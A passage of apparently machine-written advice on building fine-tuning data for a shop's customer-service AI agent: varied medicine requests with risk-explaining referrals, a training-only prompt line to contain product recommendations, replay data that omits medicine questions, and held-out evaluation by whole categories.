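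The 60 medicine requests should cover many products, concern adults, children and animals, and take the form of questions, instructions and anecdotes. At least half of the prompts should leave the rule out. Each reply should explain the particular risk before referring the customer, and the wording of the referral should vary. The close cases should include dishwasher tablets, shampoo, a broken thermometer and the delivery date of a box of ibuprofen. If the shop also serves Dutch customers, some examples in every row should be in Dutch, so that the instruction about language applies to part of the data.

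The shop could add "Recommend another product to the customer" to the training prompts for replies that recommend an extra product, then leave the line out when the agent serves customers. It should add the line only to those prompts, as Tan and colleagues did with the Spanish half of their mixture. Before training, it should check that the line makes the original model recommend extra products more often without also making it warmer.

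The replay examples in the last row of the table could undo part of the training from the other rows. Under the default prompt, the original model sometimes recommends a dose. If the 60 replay requests included questions about medicines, the original model's answers would train the new model to recommend doses too, and the referral would be confined to the help desk along with the tone. The shop should therefore leave medicine questions out of the replay examples and let the 20 plain referrals cover them.

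Holding out a random tenth of this dataset would again test only familiar cases, so the shop would do better to hold out whole medicines, one type of animal and one form of request, and to write new close cases for them. It should run these under the help-desk prompt, under a reworded version and with no system prompt, and compare each rate with the original model's.
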